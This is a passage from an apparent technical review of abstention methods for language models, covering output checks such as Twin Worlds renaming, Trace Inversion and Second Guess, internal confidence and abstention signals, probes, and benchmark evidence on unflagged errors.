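Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer *a*. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15", then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47. Thinking raised the average C on all five benchmarks for both models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Thinking also made the models more accurate, so the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell by a factor of about 2.7, but disagreement among samples was a weaker sign of the errors that remained.

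*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that high-agreement answers were always more accurate than the average for all answers, but were still right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Even at 83%, a system should not accept an answer without further checks when errors have serious consequences.

Asking a different model helps to the extent that it makes different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found more overlap on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got the same 15 of the 46 shared questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as many as expected by chance. Two models can learn the same misconception from similar training data.

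### Twin Worlds: changing the names

If every sample follows the same cue, a better check is to change the cue. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that a model should answer from supplied passages. A familiar name can prompt a model to answer from memory even if the passages don't support the answer. For example, a model asked who runs Procter & Gamble may name a chief executive, possibly one who has since left, even if the passages are only about the company's products.

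The method has five steps:

1. A program finds the people, organizations, places and dates in the question and the passages.
2. It replaces each name with an invented one of the same type. It uses the same replacement throughout and never gives two names the same one. It moves dates by up to ten years.
3. The model answers three versions of the question, each with different invented names. These are the "twin worlds".
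4. The program changes any invented name in an answer back to the original, and a separate language model judges whether the result matches the model's answer to the original question.
5. If the share of matches is at least 0.60, the system gives the original answer. Otherwise it abstains.

The score is

s = (1/k) Σ Agree(πᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ), y)

where *k* is the number of renamed versions, *y* is the original answer, yᵢ is the answer to version *i*, and πᵢ⁻¹ changes the names in that version back. "Agree" is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With three versions, the score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the threshold of 0.60 requires at least two matches.

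Suppose a passage states that Anna Berg founded Norwell Foods and that Paul Hahn now runs it. Asked who runs the company, the model answers "Paul Hahn". In the three renamed versions, Hahn becomes Orin Vael, Elian Voss and Casen Drel. If the model answers "Orin Vael", "Elian Voss" and "no information", the first two change back to "Paul Hahn" and the third does not match, so the score is 2/3 and the system gives the answer. Now suppose the passage mentions only Berg, and the model recalled Hahn from its training data. The invented company name would not prompt the model to recall Hahn, so the model would probably reply "no information" three times. The score would be 0, and the system would abstain.

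Changing the names back matters because the right answer should change when the names do. *Invariance* means that the answer stays the same when the input changes, and *equivariance* means that it changes correspondingly. A test of invariance would penalize the model for answering "Orin Vael", which is correct in the first renamed version, and reward it for still answering "Paul Hahn", a name that the passage no longer contains. Tests of invariance and equivariance give the same result when the answer is not a name. In one of the paper's examples, a politician's occupation should remain "dentist" whatever his name is.

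### How well Twin Worlds works

Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small on 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The passages in HotpotQA and MIRAGE support an answer, but those in the part of FaithEval they used never do, so every abstention there counts as correct. In FEVER, models judge whether passages support or refute a claim, and a third of the claims lack enough evidence either way.

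The table shows results for GPT-5.1. The Sufficient Context method (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Context Perturbation checks whether the answer is stable when the passages change.

| Method | Abstention: FaithEval | Abstention: HotpotQA | Abstention: MIRAGE | F1: HotpotQA | F1: MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.933 | 0.916 |
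| Self-consistency | 16.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Context Perturbation | 50.9% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 0.908 | 0.863 |
| Sufficient Context | 70.7% | 14.3% | 49.6% | 0.842 | 0.594 |
| Twin Worlds | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.940 | 0.932 |

Twin Worlds and Sufficient Context abstained on almost the same share of the unsupported questions, but Sufficient Context also declined nearly half of the MIRAGE questions. With Twin Worlds, abstention on FaithEval rose from 24.7% to 64.1% for Llama 4 Scout and from 28.8% to 65.6% for Mistral Small. All three models still answered at least 29% of the questions they should have declined.

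The gains in F1 on the answerable benchmarks are small, and abstention cannot explain them. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.9% on HotpotQA and from 91.3% to 93.0% on MIRAGE. But the method can only keep or withhold the original answer, so it cannot correct a wrong one. The extra correct answers must come from something else, such as a different prompt or variation between runs.

Two other results suggest that Twin Worlds withholds more good answers than the table implies. In a comparison with human judgments on 200 questions from HotpotQA and MIRAGE, it agreed with people on 86% of the questions they considered answerable and declined the other 14%. In a separate test on passages that supported the answer, GPT-5.1's answers matched the original in only 80% of the renamed versions. Both results are hard to reconcile with an abstention rate of 0.5% or less. Users would need to measure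 the rate on their own questions before relying on that figure.

On FEVER, Twin Worlds had the highest F1 with all three models. F1 rose only from 0.70 to 0.72 with GPT-5.1, but from 0.48 to 0.61 with Mistral Small. Contrastive decoding had slightly higher accuracy than Twin Worlds with GPT-5.1.

Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which self-consistency and Sufficient Context both favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for self-consistency and 11% for Sufficient Context. Choosing the questions this way guaranteed that those two methods would do badly, so the comparison is not fair to them, but it does show that renaming catches errors they miss. Four methods that were not used to choose the questions abstained on 18% to 31%.

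One of these questions asks what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" in all five ordinary samples. After renaming, it answered "winger" once and "no information" twice. This gave a score of 0.33, and the system abstained.

### What makes the renaming work

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on a reliability score from 0 to 1, which combines correct answers and appropriate abstention. The full method scored 0.971 for GPT-5.1.

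| Change | Reliability score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.971 |
| One renamed version instead of three | 0.927 |
| Six versions instead of three | 0.967 |
| Replacements of any type | 0.921 |
| Two names may share a replacement | 0.928 |
| No changing back of names | 0.904 |
| Well-known real names instead of invented ones | 0.868 |

Real replacement names did the most damage, probably because the model has memorized facts about them. The test on supporting and non-supporting passages shows this more directly. With invented names, GPT-5.1's answers matched the original in 80% of versions when the passage supported the answer and 22% when it did not. With real names, the figures were 69% and 48%, which makes the two kinds of passage much harder to tell apart. Rewording the mentions of each name gave 81% and 80%, so it was useless for distinguishing them.

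The scores in the table are useful only for comparing versions of the method. With GPT-5.1, the full method's reliability score was 0.971 on the 500 questions used here, but it averaged 0.81 over the four benchmarks in the main experiment.

The method needs questions that revolve around names, so it does not suit most mathematics or instructions for carrying out a task. The program that looks for names missed at least one name in 4.3% of questions and gave a name the wrong type in 1.8%. With GPT-5.1, running the model four times took 3.8 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single run. All the tests were in English.

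### Trace Inversion: rebuilding the question

A model can also go wrong by answering a slightly different question from the one it received. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) checks for this error with a method called Trace Inversion. The model first writes out its reasoning. It then tries to reconstruct the question from that reasoning alone. If the reconstructed question differs from the real one, the system abstains.

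Three tests compare the original question with the reconstructed one, and a majority vote decides whether they differ. The first measures how close the questions are as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In the second, the model itself judges whether both questions have the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, to check whether the original question supports everything in the reconstructed one.

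In one example, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a taxi on Uber, and the question is "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" The description does not contain the answer, so a model should abstain. The model gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question as who is "more likely" to be uncomfortable. This change reveals that the model had used a stereotype about age to make up for the missing information. The embedding test did not detect the difference, but Granite Guardian did.

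Gourabathina and colleagues compared Trace Inversion with five other methods on nine datasets and four models, measuring how often each method made the correct decision to answer or abstain. A decision is correct if the system gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. Trace Inversion did best in 33 of the 36 dataset-model pairs, with an average lead of 8.7 percentage points over the strongest alternative in each. The table shows averages over the nine datasets.

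| Model | Best other method | Trace Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 51.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.4% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.4% | 73.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.8% | 76.2% |

These effects are larger than those of Twin Worlds on answerable questions, but more than a fifth of the decisions were still wrong. Two of Trace Inversion's three losses were on Knowledge Crosswords, a set of puzzles about linked facts, where it trailed the best alternative by 12 points with gpt-oss-120b. Its lead was often large on questions that may have no answer. On a dataset that mixes ordinary and unsolvable mathematics problems, phi-4 made 75.7% of its decisions correctly with Trace Inversion, compared with 51.6% with the next best method.

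The best way to compare the questions depended on the subject. On mathematics and general knowledge, comparing embeddings alone gave the right decision 84.2% of the time, against 80.7% for the majority vote. Over all the datasets, the majority vote was right 73.2% of the time, and the best single test, Granite Guardian, 70.4%. A user who asks only one kind of question might therefore do as well with a single test, which would also take less computation.

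The method can miss a cue that the written reasoning leaves out, or a bad answer to a question the model understood. For example, a question reconstructed from the flawed Putnam solution would probably match the original.

### Second Guess: adding an option

In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) designed a less compute-intensive check for small models answering multiple-choice questions. The model first chooses among four options, then answers the question again with "I don't know" added to the options at a random position. If its answer changes, even to another of the original options, the system abstains.

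The test of Second Guess covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each answering 100 questions from each of four datasets, for 1,600 answers in all. The models got 644 wrong at first. Second Guess withheld half of these (322) and 149 of the 956 right answers. Accuracy rose from about 60% across all answers to an average of 68% among those it still gave.

The method abstained 471 times and prevented 322 errors. Under Chow's rule, this was worthwhile if an abstention was less than 322/471, or about 68%, as bad as an error. The benefit was greatest on difficult questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level questions, the combined share of wrong answers given and right answers withheld fell from 68% to 42%. This share did not change for Qwen3-4B on commonsense questions, 86% of which the model already answered correctly.

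The models chose the new option, "I don't know", in only 32 of the 471 abstentions. In the other 439, they switched to another of the original four options. Adding an option also shifts the position of some of the others, so part of the effect may be the sensitivity to order that Ding found. Such sensitivity would still be a useful warning that the answer is fragile, but it would not mean that the model had detected a gap in its knowledge.

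The comparison with self-checking, in which the model reviews its own answer and abstains if it rejects it, understates the benefit of Second Guess. The reported share of bad outcomes is 32.6% for self-checking and 29.4% for Second Guess, but the self-checking figure seems to leave out right answers that the model withheld. For Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, the published accuracy and error rate imply that self-checking reduced the number of right answers from 80 to 58, but the reported share of bad outcomes is 9%, which is just the rate of wrong answers.

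Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not test models that write out their reasoning, and they expect smaller gains for more capable models. The 322 remaining errors are the most likely to come from a stable shortcut, since an extra option does not weaken a cue that the model always follows.

### What these checks detect

These checks do not measure uncertainty about concepts, as the faults from the first section show. Suppose a language model reads traffic reports and treats a pedestrian as a red light. Twin Worlds changes names and dates but not the word "pedestrian", so the model would give the same answer in every version and pass. The answer would also pass Second Guess if the confusion was stable. Trace Inversion might detect the confusion, because reasoning that mentioned only a red light would lead to a different question. But it would then also make the model abstain under the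 original traffic rule, where the confusion is harmless.

Twin Worlds would also fail to detect the shortcut on the Schmeichel question. Consistent renaming would change the names of the father, the son and the organization, but the question and the passage would still share keywords, so a model that matched those keywords could give the same title every time and score 1. Trace Inversion could catch the skipped step if the written reasoning never mentioned the father, but not if the model mentioned him without using the information.

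Researchers can test a model's concepts from outside by asking it several related questions about each one and checking whether it applies the concept consistently. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) did this for medical concepts. Models that differed in consistency also differed in how prone they were to known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur. The measure may help in choosing between models, but this result gives no reason to use it to decide which answers to withhold.

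Twin Worlds comes closest to testing for a particular shortcut, reliance on familiar names. It tests whether the model can get the same answer from the passages without those names, but a high score does not prove that the original answer came from the passages. Suppose the model answered from memory that Paul Hahn runs Norwell Foods, without using the passage that confirms it. In the renamed versions, it would have to use the passage and would find the matching invented name each time, so the score would be 1. For most users, this high score is a good feature, because the shortcut is justified when the passages support the answer.

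The harder case is when the model remembers a correct answer that the passages do not support. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Memory was only part of the reason, since models also got some questions right that they could not answer without the passages. Suppose a system abstains on 70% of 1,000 such questions, regardless of whether the model's answer is right. If the model is 35% accurate, the system would withhold 245 correct answers and prevent 455 errors. If the model is 62% accurate, it would withhold 434 correct answers and prevent only 266 errors.

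FaithEval cannot measure this loss because it counts every abstention as correct. Joren and colleagues advise against relying on sufficiency alone because of this loss. When they combined sufficiency with the model's confidence, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2 to 10%. Whether an unsupported but correct answer is acceptable depends on the task. A question about what a contract requires must be answered from that contract, so a system should abstain if the text does not provide an answer. But a user who asks a general assistant for the capital of France gains nothing if it abstains just because the retrieved pages do not mention Paris.

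## Abstention triggered by signals inside the model

Outside checks use only a model's text, but someone with access to its weights can also read its activations, or alter them and see how its behavior changes. Such experiments show fairly clearly that language models abstain when an internal signal of confidence is low. It is much less clear whether activations also show why a model gave an answer, which matters because a model can be confident in an answer it reached through a shortcut. The language models below have no explicit concept layer, and most are small and have open weights.

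### Confidence as the trigger

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a model's confidence determines when it abstains. The experiment has four phases:

1. The model answers 1,000 four-option factual questions and cannot abstain. The researchers record the probability it gives to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy. They also show the model its answer and ask it to rate its confidence in words.
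2. The model answers the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.
3. The researchers raise or lower the model's confidence from inside and measure how often it abstains.
4. The prompt tells the model to abstain if its confidence is below a stated threshold, which varies from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones, and had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or wording. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Abstaining cut errors from 363 to 134, but it also cut right answers from 637 to 300. Under Chow's rule, the 566 abstentions were worthwhile only if an abstention was less than about 40% as bad as an error.

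The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention, using Gemma 3 27B because its weights are public. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. They then used a technique called *activation steering*, in which adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on new questions raised its confidence and subtracting it lowered its confidence. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, and about a quarter from changes in how the model acted on a given level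 of confidence.

Steering changed how often the model abstained much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. Accuracy among the answers it gave was 53.7% at the lowest abstention rate and 59.2% at the highest. Moving from the lowest rate to the highest would withhold about 300 correct answers and prevent about 290 errors per 1,000 questions.

In the fourth phase, higher thresholds led to more abstention, but GPT-4o did not follow them closely. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

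Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether Gemma abstains because of a separate internal sign that its answer is wrong. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, to predict whether each answer was correct. They then removed the part of the probe's score that the two confidence measures explained. The remainder predicted abstention with an AUC of 0.51, no better than chance.

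A model that relies on a shortcut with high confidence, as the driving model does, would therefore not abstain under this method. Even a perfect internal signal of correctness would not reveal the driving model's confusion under the original traffic rule, because "stop" is the correct answer.

The correctness probe was weak, with an AUC of 0.59, so a better one might have given a different result. The same activations also predicted abstention with an AUC of 0.77 after the researchers had accounted for both confidence measures. Neither question difficulty nor the spread of probability over the four options explained this extra signal, and its nature is unknown. It could carry information about how the model reached its answer, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does.

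A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence, and only later decide whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Four models without extended reasoning took two tests each, and in all eight cases their ratings in words predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUC. The probabilities of the answer options usually predicted both about equally well. In two Gemma models, activations recorded before any mention of abstaining already predicted the decision. A rating of "almost certain" therefore mainly shows that the model will stand by its answer, and it may do so even when the answer comes from a shortcut.

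### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. Just before its first word, a language model computes a score for every token it might produce. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". If this margin is positive, the model favours answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

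Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a block that processes the information at each word. Nguyen and colleagues gave every head and block an adjustable gate that could turn it off. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every gate on in one run and off in another. Parts that stayed on despite pressure to turn off promote answering, and parts that stayed off despite pressure to turn on promote abstention. Parts that followed the pressure in both runs have little influence on the decision.

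In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the influential parts made up a median of 5.2% of the total. Parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstention in later ones. The later parts often failed to reverse the tendency to answer that had already built up, and the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Moderately amplifying the abstention parts reduced such unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

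Nguyen and colleagues did better by training a small network to decide whether to abstain based on the individual contributions of these parts. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. If half the test questions were unanswerable, as the published averages imply, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%, so most of the benefit came from answering more of the answerable questions. On two benchmarks not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points.

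The study does not isolate reliance on shortcuts, since it leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. Its closest case is MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions with one necessary document removed. A model that answers anyway may have skipped a step, remembered the missing fact, or guessed, and the circuit does not distinguish among these.

### Directions for different reasons to decline

The survey by Wen and colleagues gives three grounds for abstention, based on the question, the model's knowledge and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) tested whether each ground has its own direction in a model's activations.

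The researchers built pairs of questions that differ only in whether the model has a reason to abstain. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" is clear, but without "2006" it is ambiguous because several films have that title. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with a fictional one, and for values, they replaced a harmful request with a harmless one. They computed each direction from 64 pairs, as the average activations for questions that call for abstention minus the average for questions that call for an answer.

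Adding a direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, made it abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional things. Abstention on harmful requests could not increase because the model already refused all of them. Subtracting a direction reduced abstention in all three cases. Random vectors of the same size had no clear effect. Adding the directions also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered.

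The directions overlapped slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.09 to 0.19 in the layers where steering worked best. Steering along one direction could therefore affect another kind of abstention. In one case, the model did not recognize a fictional film character, but after the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it invented an actress who had played her.

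Activations partly distinguish one reason for declining from another, which is evidence that they reflect more than a single level of confidence. But none of the three directions represents an unsound reason for giving an answer. To look for one that does, researchers could extend the matched-pair method by comparing questions that a model answers from the evidence with near-identical questions that it answers from a cue. They would first need to establish which questions are which by removing the cue.

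Familiar names can also suppress abstention. Itai and colleagues summarize work by Lindsey and others (2025), who found a circuit that makes a model decline by default. Patterns of activation that respond to familiar names, called known-entity *features*, switch this circuit off so the model answers. If they switch it off when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not, the model makes up an answer. Lindsey and others induced both refusals and made-up answers by intervening on this mechanism.

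Here the decision to answer itself relies on a shortcut, because it depends on familiarity rather than knowledge. The mechanism might also explain why Twin Worlds works better with invented replacement names than with well-known real ones. A well-known name could switch off the default refusal even when the passage does not support an answer. This explanation is untested because the Twin Worlds experiments did not examine activations.

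### Reading concepts from activations

To detect a reasoning shortcut from inside, one has to find out which concepts the model has inferred, and there are several ways to do so:

- A probe can predict a concept from activations if someone supplies labelled examples. For the driving case, these could be written traffic reports marked "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The probe's output is a probability that the concept is present.
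- A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then study the texts that activate each feature and give it a name, which may or may not fit.
- A *concept-bottleneck* layer builds the concepts into the language model itself, as in the restaurant reviewer from the first section. An engineer can change a score directly to test its effect, but has to choose the concepts in advance.

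Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used features from a sparse autoencoder to distinguish known from unknown cases in questions about countries for Gemma 2 2B. For capitals, the features had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for uncertainty measured from the model's output. For official languages, the figures were 0.93 and 0.42. Wagner also cites Patel and others (2026), who used sparse autoencoders and found that distinct features encode uncertainty and correctness. Both results concern what a model knows or how sure it is, and neither identifies a cue behind an answer.

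In principle, the same tools could find a shortcut. If a feature represents a suspicious cue, such as a hint in the prompt, a researcher can switch the feature off and see whether the answer changes. This is the internal version of removing the cue from the input. Probes for "pedestrian" and "red light" could provide concept-level uncertainty, and a system could apply the earlier abstention test to the combinations of concepts that are plausible given the probes' outputs.

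A probe's uncertainty may not match the model's. Its prediction may be uncertain because it was trained on too few examples, or confident about a concept that the model represents but does not use, such as "father" in the Schmeichel question. To show that an answer depends on a concept, a researcher has to change the concept in the activations and check that the answer changes as the rule requires.

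If a model had completely merged two concepts, such as a pedestrian and a red light, its activations would be the same for both, and an unsupervised method would find no sign of uncertainty in those activations. A probe trained on correct labels could still reveal the confusion by failing to distinguish the two, but a researcher would first have to suspect that the model confuses them and obtain the labels.

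### When the probe takes a shortcut

A probe is a trained model, so it can learn a shortcut too. If unanswerable questions in its training data tend to be philosophical and answerable ones factual, the probe can score well by recognizing philosophical questions.

Wagner measured this problem in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. On SelfAware, a benchmark whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, probes of the models' activations separated the two almost perfectly, but a classifier given only the words of the question did nearly as well. Wagner then used CREPE, a set of real questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", some of which rest on a false assumption. Because all the questions come from the same forum, their wording is much less useful for telling the two kinds apart.

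| Signal | AUC on SelfAware | AUC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question only | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Probe on activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware, applied to CREPE | – | 0.65–0.70 |

Most of the near-perfect result was therefore specific to SelfAware, but a moderate signal remained, and it was more predictive than either the wording of the questions or the model's output confidence. The last row is a useful control because a probe that had learned only SelfAware's vocabulary should fail on questions from elsewhere. Wagner also tested identically worded questions about real and invented countries. A probe trained on SelfAware separated these with an AUC of 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B, the only model tested this way.

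The matched pairs of Itai and colleagues serve the same purpose. Directions they computed from unmatched datasets had weaker effects on behaviour, which suggests those directions had picked up irrelevant differences. These controls help to show what a probe has detected, but showing that the model uses that information requires an intervention such as steering, and Wagner did not intervene on the activations.

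Even a sound probe for answerability would be unsuitable for detecting most shortcuts. Wagner divided answers into correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. The probe gave nearly the same scores to the first two groups. Correct answers reached through shortcuts fall into the first group, and the experiment does not separate them from well-founded ones.

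Combining answerability with confidence helps with ordinary errors. Separate thresholds for the two signals let Llama 3.1 8B give 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% for a threshold on confidence alone under the same limits on both kinds of error. These figures are imprecise because the test contained only 16 correct answers.

### Recognizing a problem and answering anyway

Even when a model can recognize a problem with a question, it often answers as if there were none. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant passages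 made these requests even rarer.

Part of this gap may be illusory, because a model that calls questions ambiguous too readily will label some ambiguous questions correctly without detecting the ambiguity. Most of the models had this bias and were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and recognized about 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

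Wagner tested whether prompting could make Llama 3.1 8B challenge false assumptions in CREPE questions. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged one. When instructed to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. Wagner then used a probe to choose which questions got that instruction, and the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. About a quarter of CREPE questions rest on a false assumption. At that rate, using the probe would raise the share of justified challenges from about 30% to 50%.

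*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studied reasoning models on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. One problem uses the symbol ⊗ without defining it, and a model assumed it meant addition and answered 0. The five models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on 18% to 52% of the unanswerable problems. Otherwise, they made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

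Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning to test whether they had detected the flaw. On problems for which a model eventually made up an answer, it could correctly answer "I don't know" when interrupted in 19% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models explained correctly at least 81% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of detection because the question revealed that the problem had no answer. Probes provided independent evidence, as most could classify problems as answerable or unanswerable with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

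The remedy uses a probe to check the model's activations after each segment of reasoning. If the probe estimates a high enough probability that the problem is unanswerable, the system inserts an instruction not to make assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information is missing, then ends the reasoning and asks for the final answer. On a test set of 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems, this raised the rate of correct abstention from 17–54% to 61–78%. Accuracy on the answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 percentage points.

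The largest gain was for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose correct abstentions rose from 21% to 74%. Most of the gain came from stopping reasoning before it reached the limit. The share of unanswerable problems on which the model hit the limit fell from 54% to 11%, while made-up answers fell only from 25% to 15%. Stopping the reasoning early without the instruction raised made-up answers to 35%. When the system intervened after the model gave "I don't know" as an intermediate answer, instead of using the probe, correct abstention reached only 42%.

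A similar monitor for shortcuts would need a signal to detect and labeled examples to learn from. Liu and colleagues could train their probe on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems because one problem in each pair had been deliberately altered to make it unanswerable. A shortcut monitor would need pairs of correct answers, one reached for a sound reason and one through a shortcut. An answer key can't distinguish them because both answers are correct. Researchers could create the labels by planting a cue and confirming that the model's answer depends on it, but they would then have to show that the monitor also works on naturally occurring cues.

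## Benchmark evidence on errors that pass unflagged

A shortcut monitor is useful if it reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users without a warning. Few benchmarks count these errors. Most report accuracy, calibration, or how often a model abstains on questions that have no answer, and a model can do well on all of these while still giving wrong answers without a warning. Most of the evidence below comes from language models without explicit concepts, and some comes from image classifiers.

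### Counting silent failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 of which contain a cue that usually points to the right answer. The cue is correct in 700 of these, and the model gets them all right with a confidence of 0.95. In the other 100 the cue misleads, and the model gets them all wrong with the same confidence. The remaining 200 questions have no cue, and the model gets 140 of them right, with a confidence of 0.70.

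The model's calibration error is only 0.06, because its confidence is exactly right on the questions without a cue and 7.5 percentage points too high on those with one. The table compares four ways of using the model. With the threshold, the model abstains when its confidence is below 0.90. The shortcut detector flags 80 of the 100 misleading cases, but also 70 of the 700 in which the cue did no harm.

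| Policy | Answers given | Right answers | Errors from the cue | Other errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 840 | 100 | 60 | 16% |
| Confidence threshold | 800 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Shortcut detector | 850 | 770 | 20 | 60 | 9.4% |
| Both | 650 | 630 | 20 | 0 | 3.1% |

The threshold lowers the error rate but catches no shortcut errors. It withholds 140 right answers to prevent 60 errors, so under Chow's rule it is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than 30% as bad as an error. The detector withholds 70 right answers to prevent 80 errors, which raises the limit to 53%.

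These figures depend heavily on the mix of questions. If the cue helped in 400 questions and misled in 400, the threshold would still let through 800 answers, half of them wrong. A detector that caught the same proportions as before would leave 140 errors in 640 answers, or 22%. On a familiar test set with no misleading cases, the same detector would only withhold right answers and would appear harmful.

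### Confidence thresholds under shift

Confidence thresholds work less well on unfamiliar data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another dataset, such as trivia or news questions. Every question had an answer in its passage. When the model used its own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, it could answer only 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers correct. It could have answered 75% if its probabilities had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The model fell short because it was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions.

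Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simpler model to predict whether the first model's answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. Coverage rose to 54% when the second model was trained only on SQuAD, and to 56% when it was also trained on examples from a third dataset. Training on some unfamiliar data thus helped, even when the test data were unfamiliar in a different way. But at a stricter target of 90% accuracy, coverage was only 29%, out of a possible 67%.

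Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text with known spurious cues, and measured accuracy separately for cases where the cue failed. Abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but helped the group with the lowest accuracy much less. In one of the datasets, MultiNLI, the cue is a negation word such as "not", as in the example from the first section. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

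When a model judged hair colour from celebrity photos, with gender as the cue, abstaining more often lowered its accuracy in the worst-performing group, because its confident answers there were more likely to be wrong than its hesitant ones. In the X-ray task, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Raising the threshold for answering did not consistently help them.

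Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group if they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. This training requires someone to identify the cue and label the groups beforehand, so it can't be used for shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

### Why better calibration is not enough

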